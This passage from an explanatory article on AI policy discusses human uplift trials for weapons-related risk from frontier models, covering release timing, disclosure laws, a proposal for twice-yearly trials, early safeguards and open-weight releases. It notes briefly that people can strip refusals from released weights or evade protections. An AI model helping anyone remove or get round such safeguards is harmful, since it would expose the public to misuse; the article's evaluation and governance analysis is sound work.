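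The retest was also narrower than the first test. It shows that people gained less from the protected model, which is what Amazon needed to know before releasing it. It doesn't show that the model lost the ability to help, so someone who got around the protections might still get the help that the first test measured.

Amazon's report on Nova 2.0 Lite mentions a study of weapons risks with nearly 800 participants, which may overlap with this one. Even with Amazon, the list of companies for 2025 and 2026 is short, but counting by company understates how many models people have tested. Active Site's laboratory trial and RAND's 2026 hacking trial, for example, both included models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Paskov and colleagues also found that some trials stay private, so a company that hasn't published a report may still have run a trial.

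Developers often decide to release a model before they have results from a human trial. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were the first models it launched under its 2025 framework, and OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group judged both to be below the "High" threshold for biology. About two months later, Active Site began a trial that included o3 and found no significant gain on its main outcome. That result is consistent with OpenAI's decision, but OpenAI did not have it when it released the models.

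### What the law asks for

Lawmakers have begun to make some of these voluntary practices mandatory. According to Paskov and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. Anthropic says the two state laws and the EU's code of practice, which accompanies the AI Act, have also started to require developers to write and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks.

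Described this way, the rules call for evaluation and disclosure, but not specifically for an uplift trial. This may be partly because they draw on developers' own frameworks, which leave the use of trials largely to the developer. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, those frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in all three places.

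A published framework lets outsiders check whether a company kept its promises, but this is of limited use when the promises are loose. OpenAI, for example, would not break its framework if its advisory group never asked for a deep dive. Disclosure rules can also discourage trials, because a company can avoid the risk of having to publish an embarrassing result by not running the trial.

Requiring developers to explain why they skipped a trial would remove some of that advantage without forcing them to run trials that can't change a decision. This need not be burdensome, as Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gives the reason in a few sentences. Someone would still have to judge whether the reason was good enough. In its scaling policy, Anthropic argues that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must submit risk analyses and whether their arguments are adequate.

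### Trials twice a year

In his commentary for METR, Luca Righetti proposes that researchers run a thorough trial of several models about twice a year, and more often later, instead of tying trials to individual releases. Developers would still run automated tests on each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests. If decision-makers needed constant evidence for a time, researchers could run a continuous trial and recruit new participants as new models came out.

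The plan works better for detecting danger than for ruling it out. If a trial found that models with a certain score on an automated test gave large uplift, developers could treat later models with similar or higher scores as dangerous without running another trial. If the trial found no large uplift, developers could conclude little about models released a few months later, most of which would score higher.

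The results would also be somewhat old. Active Site published its findings about eight months after its first session. If trials took that long and results came out every six months, the latest published evidence would always be about models that were available eight to 14 months earlier. Cutting analysis and publication to one month would reduce this to three to nine months, which is still a long time given that Anthropic alone introduced four models in the nine weeks from early April to early June 2026.

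Righetti therefore wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. Recent classifiers for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that waited for a worrying result would have to delay its next release or go ahead without protection. Using safeguards early also lets a developer find their weaknesses and reduce the number of harmless scientific questions they block. He suggests that companies think in advance about which results would make the safeguards mandatory, since they should start building them before that point. In its framework, OpenAI similarly commits to starting work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision.

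The schedule depends on the developer being able to correct a mistake. If a developer offers a model only through its own servers and a trial later finds more uplift than expected, the developer can tighten the safeguards for everyone. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case if misuse is unlikely. He says the argument fails for releases that developers can't roll back, or when the possible harm between trials is too great or the wait is too long.

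The need for a trial before release is clearest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. People can keep copies and remove the model's refusals, so a trial that finds a danger six months later comes too late. Anyone who steals a closed model can do the same, and Anthropic considers such theft a real risk for Mythos 5.

A developer can't correct an error after it releases a model's weights, so it has to run the trial before release and hold it to a higher standard. OpenAI's framework says that if the company plans to release the weights, tests should account for fine-tuning, or further training by outsiders. The developer should also accept less risk. If it would tolerate only a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, a negative result from a trial with 80% power would be enough only if it had put that chance below about 5% before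 the trial. A developer that couldn't reach that level of confidence in time could still offer the model through its own servers and keep the weights private until it had better evidence.
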